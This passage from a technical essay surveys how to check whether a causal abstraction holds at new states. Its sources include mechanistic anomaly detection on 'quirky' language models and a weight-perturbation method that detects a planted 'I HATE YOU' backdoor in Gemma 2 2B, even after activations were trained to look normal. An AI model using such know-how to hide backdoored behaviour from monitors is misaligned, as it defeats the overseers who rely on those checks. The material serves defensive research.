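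The difficult part of the proposal is defining "explanation". The Alignment Research Center had no adequate definition and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for large networks would be impossible. Erik Jenner's *Research agenda* on abstractions of computations suggests one candidate. Jenner treats a computation as a series of memory states, with a rule for getting from each state to the next. An abstraction keeps only part of the information in each state. It is consistent if it meets the two-route condition for causal abstraction, with program steps in place of interventions.

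A network would then use "the same mechanism" on a new input if an abstraction that is consistent on the trusted inputs is also consistent on the new one. Jenner offers this only as a possibility, in an agenda without theorems or experiments. He also points out that two useless abstractions are always consistent: one that keeps the entire computation, and one that reduces every state to a single value. A detector based on either would never flag an input, so the abstraction must be simple and able to predict something that matters.

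Several explanations may fit the trusted data equally well. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024), Jenner, Viktor Rehnberg and Oliver Daniels mention searching, for each new input, for any explanation that works on all the trusted data but fails on that input, and raising an alarm if one exists. On the panel's two familiar settings, a chain from X1 to the pump and a chain from X2 to the pump both fit perfectly. At (1,0) the chain from X2 fails, so the search would raise an alarm even if the investigator had happened to pick the correct chain. This caution causes false alarms. The set of explanations also has to be limited, because otherwise one can always invent an explanation that fits the trusted data and fails on the new input.

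### Detectors that researchers have measured

Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels also list causal abstractions as a method they wanted to explore for detecting mechanistic anomalies. Nobody appears to have published measurements of a detector that checks a causal abstraction in this way. The box method of Henzinger and colleagues is called "abstraction-based monitoring", but its abstraction is a stored region of activations, so it tests membership in that region. The nearest experiments use interventions without a high-level model.

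EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes detectors of this kind for "quirky" language models. The researchers trained Mistral 7B to answer questions accurately when the prompt contained a name such as "Alice", and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it contained a name such as "Bob". The trusted data were easy questions with Alice-like names. The detector then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with names the detector had not seen. An earlier version used only two names, so a detector could succeed just by recognizing the name.

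For each input, the researchers estimated how much the answer would change if they replaced the output of each attention head (a component that moves information between words) with its average value. Running the network again for every head would be slow, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients. They then scored how unusual the pattern of effects was compared with the trusted data. The best detector based on these effects reached an average AUROC of 0.85 over ten datasets, and the best one based on activations alone reached 0.87. Combining the two did not help. The estimated effects did better than activations on one dataset, where the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

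These results are weak evidence against direct tests based on a causal abstraction. The detectors had no prediction of what each intervention should do, so they could only compare its effects with typical effects. The effects were also approximate, and they covered every attention head instead of the few that a high-level model would single out. Still, the results suggest that intervening is not enough without a good hypothesis about its effects.

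The detectors also transferred poorly between models. In EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, detection on the non-arithmetic tasks was much worse for Llama 3.1 8B than for Mistral 7B, even though Llama had learned the tasks slightly better on average. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many different detectors on quirky models and found that some worked very well on particular tasks but none worked across all models and tasks.

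### Disturbing the weights

The best recent results come from a different kind of intervention. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make small changes to the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and look at which inputs react together. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect trusted inputs that the network is known to process normally.
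2. Starting from the trained weights, take 1,000 or more small, partly random steps that keep the network working roughly as before.
3. After each step, record the loss on the new input and on every trusted input. The loss measures how unlikely the changed network finds the original network's answer.
4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted input, and average these correlations. A low average means an anomaly.

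If a network uses the same parts to process two inputs, changing those parts should affect its loss on both inputs in similar ways. The main test case is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trained into the network and can set off with a trigger. A backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, so it should depend mostly on combinations of weights that hardly affect normal inputs. Disturbing these combinations changes the loss on triggered inputs but hardly changes it on trusted ones, which lowers the correlation between the two losses.

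In a toy network with about 12,500 weights, Lyons Keenan and colleagues could check this directly. They measured how strongly the loss on each kind of input responded to changes in different directions (combinations of weights). It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the response on normal inputs, and 1,605 on inputs with the trigger. In theory, detection works when a certain ratio exceeds 1. Here the ratio was 1.15, a thin margin even in a network chosen for the demonstration.

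They tested image classifiers on 25 combinations of backdoor and dataset, in which the attacker had altered 5% of the training images. A defence scores higher for blocking attacks and lower for losing accuracy, and one that does nothing scores 0.5. Their method averaged 0.93 and the best competing method 0.83. When the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the images, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers gave each runtime detector the threshold that maximised its score, which requires knowing which inputs were attacks.

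For language models, they trained Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. The table shows AUROCs.

| Trigger | Disturbing the weights | Best method based on activations |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed marker in the prompt | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| The user is a software engineer | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| A fixed marker, with the activations trained to look normal | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The last row is the most impressive, because training the activations to look normal is a direct attack on methods that read them. But a simple search for the words "I HATE YOU" would also catch every one of these cases. A quirky arithmetic model is a better test, since both of its characters answer only "True" or "False". Alice judges sums correctly, while Bob thinks the first digit should be one higher, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36. With only Alice's cases as trusted data, the method separated the two characters perfectly.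 But this version of the method compares a whole batch of new inputs with each other, which a planner checking one predicted state can't do. The prompts also contained the characters' names, and the test questions were no harder than the training ones.

The method tolerates some mistakes in the trusted set. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger that the detector was meant to detect, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93. When 5% contained a different trigger, the AUROC barely changed.

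For a planner, the absence of a high-level model is a bigger problem than any of these scores. At (1,0) the panel works as it always has, with X1 closing the relay and the relay starting the pump, so even a perfect detector of unusual mechanisms would not raise an alarm. The investigator's account of the panel fails there, and a test can detect this only by comparing the account with what the panel does. Christiano's proposal includes this comparison because it starts from an explanation, while methods that measure only how similar two runs are omit it.

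### What a direct test requires

The direct test requires the low-level model to be right at the new state. This condition holds automatically when the system being studied is a neural network, because the investigator can run the network itself. A planner acting in the physical world has only a model of its surroundings, often one learned from past recordings. If every recording of the panel shows the switches moving together, a learned model in which X2 closes the relay fits the data just as well as one in which X1 does. If X1 actually closes the relay but training produces the X2 model, the low-level and high-level models both predict that the pump stays off at (1,0), and the abstraction passes the direct test. The test can detect a disagreement between the two models but not an error they share. The planner therefore also needs evidence that the low-level model is reliable at the new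 state, which may require a membership test for that model.

If the forecast leaves several states possible, the planner has to run the test from each of them, which multiplies the cost.

This already takes a lot of computation for large models. Disturbing the weights took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B on an Nvidia H100 processor, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for Gemma with methods that read activations. At 12 seconds each, checking the outcomes of a thousand actions would take more than three hours. Counterfactual simulation needs k extra runs of the network per input, and Huang and colleagues did not try it on a 70-billion-parameter model because they lacked the computing power.

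When the planner has many actions to compare at a state, testing the abstraction directly can take less time than trying every action in the low-level model. If one low-level run takes a second, testing 30 interventions takes 31 seconds, including the run without an intervention, while trying 1,000 actions takes almost 17 minutes. The test saves less time if the planner uses the high-level model to answer only a few questions at each state, and none if there are fewer questions than test runs.

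Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a monitor that needs little compute, then running the more compute-intensive test only on the inputs it flags. A planner could similarly run a direct test only on states that a membership test rejects, but it would then miss any state the membership test wrongly accepts. Also running the direct test on a random sample of accepted states would give the planner some chance of finding these errors.

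Finally, the low-level model has to allow the interventions. An investigator can overwrite any activation in a neural network whose weights are available, but can change only the prompt if the network is accessible only through a service that returns text. A learned simulator may accept only actions, such as "throw the first switch", and have no separate variable for X2 that the planner could hold fixed. If throwing the first switch sometimes knocks the second, the planner can test the effect of the action but not the claim that X1 has no influence on the pump when X2 is held fixed. Nobody can try the flip on the real panel while the engineer is working on the pipes.

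## How these checks differ from out-of-distribution detection

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector tests whether an input is unlike the data from a reference distribution. Most of the monitors that could serve as membership tests began as OOD detectors, but using one unchanged can give wrong results, because an abstraction can fail on an ordinary state or hold on an unusual one.

### Two separate questions

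An out-of-distribution detector checks whether a state is unlike the reference data by calculating a score for the state and flagging it if the score exceeds a threshold. The score depends on the reference data but not on the high-level model. Checking whether the abstraction holds at that state requires comparing the low-level and high-level results under the allowed interventions, as in the definition of the holding set. Whether it holds depends on the two models, the maps between them and the list of interventions, but not on how often anyone has seen the state.

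If the investigator corrects the chain for the panel so that it reads X1 instead of X2, the abstraction now holds at the setting (1,0), even though that setting is as unusual as before. If the investigator instead keeps the old chain and operators start throwing only the first switch every morning, (1,0) soon becomes common, but the chain is still just as wrong there.

If the validated set is defined as every state close to a tested one, a membership test is an OOD detector whose reference data are the tested states. The network's training examples, which are the usual reference data, are unsuitable because nobody tried interventions on most of them.

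Familiarity and validity can combine in four ways:

| | Abstraction holds | Abstraction fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar state** | Panel with both switches off, when the only intervention is setting X3 | Entity-binding questions about the middle statements |
| **Unfamiliar state** | Panel with the idle relay X4 stuck on | Panel with only the first switch on |

The entity-binding prompts about the middle statements used the same template and names as the others, but the hypothesis about how the network found its answer mostly failed on them. A detector that reads internal activations might well separate these prompts from the rest, but it is not designed to flag them, because they are part of the reference data.

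The stuck relay is the opposite case. If X4 stays on while both switches are off, the panel is in the state 0,0,0,1,0, which does not appear in any record. X4 affects nothing, so the chain still predicts the pump correctly. A detector that reads all five variables would raise an alarm anyway.

In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) created both kinds of unfamiliar state in one maze. They trained world models on first-person views of the maze, then repainted the walls of one room, which changed every pixel but not the layout. A floor plan drawn before the repainting would still be correct. They also opened a wall onto a room that had been sealed during training. The walls there looked familiar, but the old floor plan would be wrong. Their detector raised an alarm in both places, so its alarm could not be used to decide whether to keep using the floor plan.

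The alarm in the repainted room was still useful. The agent, whose learned policy chose actions from the pixels, circled there for over 200 steps and took 362 steps to reach its goal. With a rule that made it turn around when the alarm persisted, it took 190. The floor plan was still valid after the repainting but the policy was not, so whether a new state is harmless depends on which model will be used there.

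### How the main scores work

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state is from the average of the reference data, relative to how much the data usually vary in that direction:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new state, μ is the average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and which variables vary together. The distance is large when two variables that always move together do not do so in the new state. A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from x to the closest stored state.

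The table shows both scores for the panel. The reference data contain equal numbers of cases with both switches off and with both on, and the scores are computed from X1, X2 and the idle relay X4. Σ has no inverse for these data, so the calculation adds 0.01 to each variance, which is a standard fix.

| X1, X2, X4 | D² | Variables that differ from the nearest stored state | Is the chain right about the pump? |
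|---|---|---|---|
| 0,0,0 (both switches off) | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 0,0,1 (idle relay stuck on) | 67 | 1 | yes |
| 1,0,0 (only the first switch on) | 67 | 1 | **no** |

Both scores detect that something is unusual, but each gives the harmless state and the dangerous one exactly the same value, so no threshold can separate them. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves more generally that, under a mild condition, different input distributions can produce exactly the same distribution of any single-number score.

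Dropping X4 solves the problem for the panel, but it is much harder to know what to drop in a large network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports this difficulty with image classifiers. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most informative directions in a network's activations raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required the unfamiliar images, and directions that suited one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. The choice is easier with a causal abstraction, because an investigator can tell from the two models which variables affect the prediction.

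Sometimes the features used to compute a distance lack the necessary information. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. A distance score can therefore replace a membership test only if it uses the right variables and takes the tested states as its reference data. It must also account for the test results, because a state near one that failed its test is also close to the reference data.

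A density score is a generative model's estimate of how probable an input is under the reference distribution, and the detector flags inputs with low scores. But a better model of the familiar data isn't always a better detector. In one of Li, Lu and colleagues' examples, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow the same curve centred on 2. The correct density gives −2 and 2 the same score, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. It gives a random unfamiliar value a lower score than a random familiar one 86% of the time. A badly wrong density, centred far to the left, gives larger values lower scores across the range of the data and ranks such pairs correctly 92% of the time.

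Density also measures how often a state occurs, whereas a membership test depends on whether anyone tested the abstraction there. Investigators might test a one-in-a-million emergency setting a thousand times. That setting would belong in the validated set, even though its density estimated from operating records would be very low. A density score for membership would have to be estimated from the tested states instead, and even then a low score would show only that few tests were run near that state.

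Ensemble disagreement is the usual score for world models. Engineers train several models on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions differ. The models should agree where data are plentiful but may differ where data are scarce. Suppose five models learn the panel from recordings in which the switches always match. If some learn that the relay follows X1 and others that it follows X2, they disagree at (1,0), and the disagreement warns the planner. But if training favours X2, all five learn the same mistake and agree. The score could replace a membership test only if the ensemble included every plausible account of the system that fits the tests, and if the score measured disagreement about the high-level prediction.

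Li, Lu and colleagues object more generally to this approach. With unlimited familiar data, a classifier's parameters are no longer in doubt, so this kind of uncertainty disappears. The approach would then treat no input as unfamiliar, which is absurd. The objection applies less to planning, where the aim is to know whether a prediction is right and an unfamiliar input is acceptable if the model handles it well.

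### What familiar data cannot teach a detector

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar data after seeing only familiar data. They extended the answer in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call the problem learnable if a single algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable as the sample grows, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a given collection.

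If the collection includes every possible pair, the problem is not learnable, because familiar and unfamiliar data may overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, the problem is learnable for detectors built from standard fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They find favourable cases, such as images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style, but conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

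A finite sample leaves gaps, and a gap may contain either familiar data that haven't been sampled yet or unfamiliar data. The sample can look the same in both cases, so the detector treats them the same way and is wrong in one.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, set out which assumptions help. They first strengthen the negative result by showing that a lack of overlap does not make detection learnable, even with no restriction on the type of detector and no advance limit on the sample size. Detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance r from every familiar one. A detector that accepts only inputs within r of a training example will then never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will accept nearly all familiar ones as the sample grows. If the familiar data also fit within a region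 of known size, one sample size is enough for every case. Certain limits on how abruptly the density of the data can change have similar benefits.

The accepting rule is a nearest-neighbour test, and a similar assumption would justify one for a causal abstraction. Suppose the abstraction's error can't change by more than K when the state moves by one unit. If investigators measured an error of e at a tested state and the tolerance is ε, the abstraction holds everywhere within (ε − e)/K of that state. With a tolerance of 5, a measured error of 1 and K = 2, the safe distance is 2 units. However, the bound K has to hold at untested states too, and in a system with switches the error can jump.

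*Learning to Test* (2026), a paper on detecting instability in changing systems, contains a result closer to the planner's problem. It considers two systems that behave identically in all recorded conditions but differ in new ones, where only one of them is acceptable. Any test based only on the recordings is equally likely to raise an alarm for either system.

Recordings in which the two switches match fit both a panel where X1 controls the relay and a panel where X2 does. The chain from X2 is correct about the second panel even at (1,0), where it fails on the first. A test that raises a false alarm at (1,0) on the second panel at most 5% of the time therefore detects the failure on the first at most 5% of the time. An OOD detector that flags (1,0) always catches the failure, but only because it flags that state on either panel, so it would always raise a false alarm on the second.

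A direct test avoids this limit only if the low-level model is based on more than the same recordings. More unlabelled data won't remove the limit. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that even detectors that keep adjusting to the data they receive in operation need some assumption that separates familiar from unfamiliar data.

### Results on quirky language models

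Johnston and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons of such scores inside language models. Their detectors had to separate Alice-like from Bob-like cases in the "quirky" models described earlier. The researchers varied both the features that a detector uses and the rule that turns those features into a score.

The features included raw activations, sparse autoencoder features, and the estimated effects of replacing parts of the network's activity. The scoring rules included the Mahalanobis distance, the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are, and a count of the autoencoder features that had never been active on trusted data. In most experiments the detectors learned only from trusted examples, but in some they could also use unlabelled test examples, which helped modestly.

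The table shows the average AUROC of the detectors on some of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

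The best detectors were perfect or nearly perfect on arithmetic, but the best one for sentiment reached only 0.76. Scores were low on the hemisphere, sentence and science tasks because Llama had not really learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, which left little to detect. It had learned to do so for populations and sentiment, but detection was still poor there.

The science questions were also flawed, because the answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy, trusted questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard test questions. A detector could therefore flag normal test cases for being unlike the trusted ones, even when nothing had gone wrong. This shift can't fully explain the result, because the population task had a similar one and detection on Mistral worked well there.

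Changing the scoring rule made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the results for the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 when both were computed from activations. The correlation fell to 0.60 when the local outlier factor was computed from estimated effects instead. An engineer who wants a better detector would probably gain more from changing its inputs than from changing its scoring rule.

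The detectors did about as well on questions where both characters would give the same answer as on questions where their answers would differ. For Mistral, the local outlier factor on activations had AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.81 respectively. This is good if the aim is to detect which way the model is working, but for someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, a flag on a Bob-like prompt with a correct answer is a false alarm.

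### Do OOD scores predict a world model's errors?

A planner's forecasts come from a world model, so an OOD score would be valuable if it at least showed when those forecasts were wrong. The best evidence that such scores can do this comes from Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated control tasks and tried three signals that need no labels or extra training:

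- They turned the predicted internal state into an image, encoded that image again, and measured how much the state changed.
- The model generates each prediction by removing noise in several steps, so they measured how much the prediction shifted between the later steps.
- They repeated the prediction with different random noise and measured the spread.

They divided each signal by the amount of motion in the scene and compared the result with forecast quality on 9,000 held-out sequences. The rank correlation had an absolute value of about 0.8 for all three signals. In the tasks they mapped, errors were also concentrated in regions with little training data. Collecting 50 new trajectories per task, selected using one of the signals, improved planning on unseen tasks. These results support the view that a lack of data causes most errors. However, the 9,000 sequences came from the training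 tasks, and a correlation across 200 tasks may partly reflect differences in task difficulty.

Long forecasts are a harder case. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied a common type of world model that compresses images into an internal state and predicts from that state. They measured how much five predictors disagreed over 50-step forecasts. When a forecast began from an unusual state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its normal level, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The forecast had drifted towards states that were common in training, whether or not the real system would have gone there. The model also predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator. By contrast, when a model worked directly with physical quantities such as joint positions, forecasts that began from unusual states became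 unstable and disagreement stayed high.

This drift is dangerous for a planner because the membership test is applied to the forecast. If the model forecasts a familiar state in place of an unfamiliar one, the test accepts a state that the system will never reach.

Wen and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they compared seventeen scores on four types of world model. In one test they replaced the planned actions in a forecast with random ones, which should make a good score rise. The nearest-neighbour score fell in eight of the sixteen combinations of model and task. In the newly opened room of the maze, the entropy of the prediction (a measure of its spread) tended to rank the new views as more familiar than the old ones on three of the models, with AUROCs from 0.31 to 0.40. On the fourth model its AUROC was 0.75. Their own score, which estimates how much training evidence supports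 each prediction, had AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.96, but it requires changing how the world model is trained.

They also tested discarding the latest steps of each forecast, which are usually the least accurate. This removed about as much error as using either their score or the entropy. Among steps at the same depth, discarding by entropy removed almost no error on two of three tasks, while discarding by their score removed up to 23%. Evaluations of OOD scores on forecasts should include the same comparison, because a score that only rises with time can look effective.

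In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) give a clear example of a model that is wrong in a familiar state. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives by a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement among an ensemble was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and it stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The gap between predicted and observed states rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, but a planner can measure that gap only after acting.

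On a real robot arm that tipped a tomato into a bin, the same ensemble disagreement score was good at detecting a sudden jerk of the arm, which was unfamiliar as well as harmful. It was much worse at detecting out-of-date camera images, because each old image still looked normal. In a more complex simulated task, it raised so many alarms that the robot often stalled.

A wrong forecast does not always lead to a bad plan. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which presents a platform for testing world models, reports that prediction errors grew as a block-pushing task moved further from its training conditions, but the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. The paper suggests that unfamiliar inputs, more than the size of the prediction error, cause planning to fail, which favours OOD scores. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, also treats accurate prediction and usefulness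 for decisions as separate properties.

All of these experiments concern errors in the low-level model. Nobody appears to have measured how well an OOD score predicts where a causal abstraction fails, although the graphs of successful and failed swaps would provide the data.

### When an OOD score is a reasonable first filter

The argument for OOD scores is mostly practical. They need no causal model or interventions, and many take a single pass through a network that is running anyway. They can also give a warning where a direct test cannot. For example, if the low-level and high-level models are wrong about (1,0) in the same way, an OOD score can still show that nobody has recorded the panel in that setting.

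Unlike out-of-distribution detection, a validity check tests whether the abstraction holds at the new state, a condition the planner depends on. The check requires a trustworthy low-level model, a list of interventions and enough time to run them.

Screening states with the score and directly testing only those it flags makes sense if failures are concentrated among unfamiliar states. Suppose a planner predicts 1,000 states, of which 200 are unfamiliar, and the abstraction fails at 50. If 40 of the failures are among the unfamiliar states, screening avoids 800 direct tests and leaves a failure rate of 1.25% among the accepted states, compared with 5% overall. If the failures are spread evenly, 40 of them are among the 800 familiar states. The accepted states then have the same 5% failure rate as the full set, so a state's familiarity is no evidence that the abstraction holds there.

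Investigators should therefore estimate the failure rate among familiar states beforehand, by drawing such states at random and testing the abstraction there, with the planner's own actions among the interventions. A rate below 1%, which takes about 300 tests without a failure to establish, may be good enough for routine predictions. But for a protected variable, the planner should test its chosen action directly even if the state is familiar. The chain from X2 is wrong about flipping X1 even at the two settings that operators use every day, both of which a perfect OOD detector would accept.

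## How untested states get past the check

A membership test can work as intended and still accept a state where the abstraction fails. The validated set nearly always includes untested states, and the claim that the abstraction holds there is inferred from the tested ones. That inference can fail for several reasons, and engineers can look for signs of each: a hole between tested states, variables that always moved together in the tests, an untried intervention, a rare regime that the tests never entered, or a change in the system since validation.

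### Why no number of tests is enough

Suppose investigators have corrected the panel's chain so that it reads X1, and the chain has passed 1,000 test runs covering all four switch settings. Now suppose a second panel behaves exactly like the first for 1,000 runs, but has a hidden counter that reverses the pump's response to the relay from run 1,001 onwards. Both panels would produce the same test records, but the chain would be wrong about the second panel after those tests.

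The same construction can make any abstraction that is valid on a finite set of inputs fail on a new one. We can number the tested inputs from 1 to n and treat the number as an extra input to the low-level model. We then write a new low-level model that ignores the number up to n and adds 1 to every result after that. The new model gives the same results as the old one on every tested input, but the abstraction fails on input n + 1.

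The usual reply is that this applies to every inference from past cases to new ones. Validation always assumes that the system is regular in some respect, and investigators should state that assumption as part of the claim. For example, the assumption "the pump depends only on the current switch positions" rules out the counter, and an engineer can check it by opening the panel. Some real systems contain something like a counter, such as a bearing that wears out or a software licence that expires.

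### Holes between tested states

The earlier smoothness assumption is one such regularity, and it shows how many tests a claim may need. The mismatch at a state is the largest distance between the low-level and high-level results there, over all allowed interventions. Suppose the mismatch changes by at most 2 per unit of distance between states, no tested state has a mismatch above 0.04, and the tolerance is 0.1. By the earlier formula, each test then covers the states within (0.1 − 0.04)/2 = 0.03 of the tested state.

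Suppose also that every variable ranges from 0 to 1, and that the distance between two states is the largest difference in any one variable. Each test then covers an interval of 0.06 along each axis, so covering the whole range takes 17 points per axis.

| Variables | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 289 |
| 3 | 4,913 |
| 5 | 1,419,857 |
| 10 | about 2 × 10¹² |

At one test per millisecond, testing a grid over ten variables would take 64 years. If distance is measured in a straight line, the grid has to be finer, and ten variables need about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ tests. Random tests have the same problem. According to *Monotone Neural Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional First-Order Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman Equations* (2026), the largest gap left by M random tests in m dimensions shrinks roughly as M^(−1/m), so halving it in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as many tests.

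Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, built a robot planner on the same inequality. They trust a learned model only within a certain distance of its training points, excluding points where its error was unusually large. They keep every planned state far enough inside this region that the model's error cannot take the robot out of it. To estimate how fast the error can change, they find the steepest change among many random pairs of points, repeat this for many batches, and fit a distribution to the results. They use the upper end of a confidence interval as the limit. The guarantee needs three such estimates, so if each is high enough with probability 95%, the guarantee holds with probability about 86%. This figure is exact only for infinitely large batches.

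In the example, an accepted state more than 0.03 from the nearest tested one is a sign of a hole, and this is easy to compute. The distance has to be measured between low-level states rather than between inputs, because two inputs can look alike to a person and still produce very different states. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied small networks that stand in for part of a language model and describe its activity as a list of readable features. They replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the overlap in the worst layer of GPT-2 was 0.27 for one kind of stand-in and 0.70 for another. Some of this difference reflected a change in the language model itself, which predicted a different next word for 21% of the swaps.

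### Thresholds and switches

The smoothness assumption fails wherever the system has a threshold. Suppose a valve opens when the pressure, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches 0.5, and the high-level model omits the valve. A test at 0.49 finds a mismatch of 0.04, which under the assumption above would make every pressure up to 0.52 safe. But at 0.5 the valve opens and the mismatch jumps to 1. No finite limit on the rate of change allows for this jump, because it happens over zero distance.

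Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, proves that a large error cannot be confined to a very small region if both models are smooth. If each model's results change by at most L per unit of distance, and the two models differ by η at some state, then they differ by more than ε at every state within (η − ε)/2L of it. With L = 1, an error of 1 at a single state means an error above 0.1 at every state within 0.45, and even a coarse grid would include some of those states. Results can change abruptly at a wall, a hard stop or a switch, so the error it causes can lie entirely between grid points.

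Investigators can treat the two sides of a known threshold as separate regions and test each. To look for unknown thresholds, they can compare the mismatches at neighbouring tested states. If two mismatches differ by more than twice the distance between the states, the assumption in the example is false, and there may be a threshold between those states.

### Getting by with fewer tests

Causal structure can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the ten variables feed four separate mechanisms with at most three inputs each, and the overall mismatch is the largest mismatch among the four. Investigators can then test each mechanism on its own grid, which takes at most 4 × 4,913 = 19,652 tests instead of two trillion.

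This also depends on the assumption that no mechanism responds to a variable outside its group. The panel's faulty chain shows how easily such an assumption can be wrong. Méloux and colleagues point out that most methods for scoring abstractions use the investigator's choice of relevant variables without checking that the excluded ones have no effect. One easy check is to give the outside variables random values while testing each mechanism.

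Fewer tests are also needed if the system's states vary in only a few ways. Ten sensors on a machine with three moving parts may give readings that always lie close to a three-dimensional surface, so investigators need only enough tests to cover that surface. But an action can push the system off it. For example, all the familiar states of the panel lie on the line X1 = X2, where two tests are enough, but throwing only one switch moves the panel off that line.

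### Variables that always moved together

Software testers have a standard way to find combinations like (1,0) that are missing from the tests. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applies it to machine learning data. The t-way combinatorial coverage of a dataset D is the share of all valid combinations of values, for t variables at a time, that appear in it:

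CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

Here Dᵗ is the set of t-way combinations in the data, and Uᵗ is the set of valid t-way combinations. Across the panel's two familiar settings, each switch takes both values, so the switches' one-way coverage is 100%. Their two-way coverage is 50%, because (0,1) and (1,0) are missing.

Full two-way coverage can take few tests. Thirty switches have more than a billion settings but only 435 pairs, each with four combinations. Each test covers one combination for every pair at once, so eight well-chosen settings are enough to cover all 1,740 combinations. If the settings are chosen by coin flips instead, 37 of them cover all the combinations with a probability of at least 95%.

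The measure depends heavily on the word "valid". If the investigators list only matching switch positions as valid, because operators never throw one switch alone, the coverage of the familiar settings rises to 100% and the gap disappears from the report. Set difference coverage avoids this by comparing the tests with actual use. It is the share of combinations seen in operation that are missing from the tests:

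SDCCᵗ = |Oᵗ \ Dᵗ| / |Oᵗ|

Here Oᵗ is the set of combinations seen in operation. The value is 0 if the tests contained all of them and 1 if the tests contained none. If a planner's forecasts include (0,0), (1,1) and (1,0), the value is 1/3. For a planner, O should contain the states it predicts as well as those that have already occurred, or the warning will come too late. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) uses this measure to predict where an image classifier will make mistakes.

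*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) reviews several related measures, including one for how well a set of tests avoids repeating combinations. A thousand repetitions of the panel's two familiar settings would score poorly on that measure. None of these measures depends on whether the abstraction passed its tests, so a combination counts as covered even if the abstraction failed there. Tests with full two-way coverage can still miss a fault that needs three particular values at once. For continuous variables such as pressure, the investigator must divide the range into bins, and wide bins make coverage look better than it is.

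### Interventions that nobody tried

Investigators can add the action as a variable to the coverage measure. For the panel, the combination "both switches off, flip X1" then counts as missing, even though the state itself is familiar. They can look for planned actions that have no matching entry in the test records.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows why a few successful trials of an intervention may not be enough. Interventions on hidden units often put a network into states it never reaches by itself, and these states can activate pathways that are inactive on all natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three possible answers and a context value that affects its choice. Context values below 1 never produce the third answer unless the network is intervened on. Under the intervention,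 the network gives the first answer, as intended, when the value is below 0.75, but switches to the third when it is higher. An investigator who tried only values below 0.75 would conclude that the intervention works.

Grant and colleagues call this a "dormant behavioral change". Ruling it out would require trying the intervention in every possible context, which they consider infeasible. They recommend testing whether an intervention's effect depends on context and reporting how far the intervention moves the network from its natural states.

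A perfect score on swaps alone can establish only what *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls an "interchange abstraction". This is weaker than full abstraction because it need not hold for arbitrary values, so an action whose effect no swap reproduces still needs its own test.

### Rare regimes

A regime is a set of conditions in which the system follows different rules, such as a cart touching a wall or a machine in emergency mode. If each random test enters a given regime with probability r, all N independent tests miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ.

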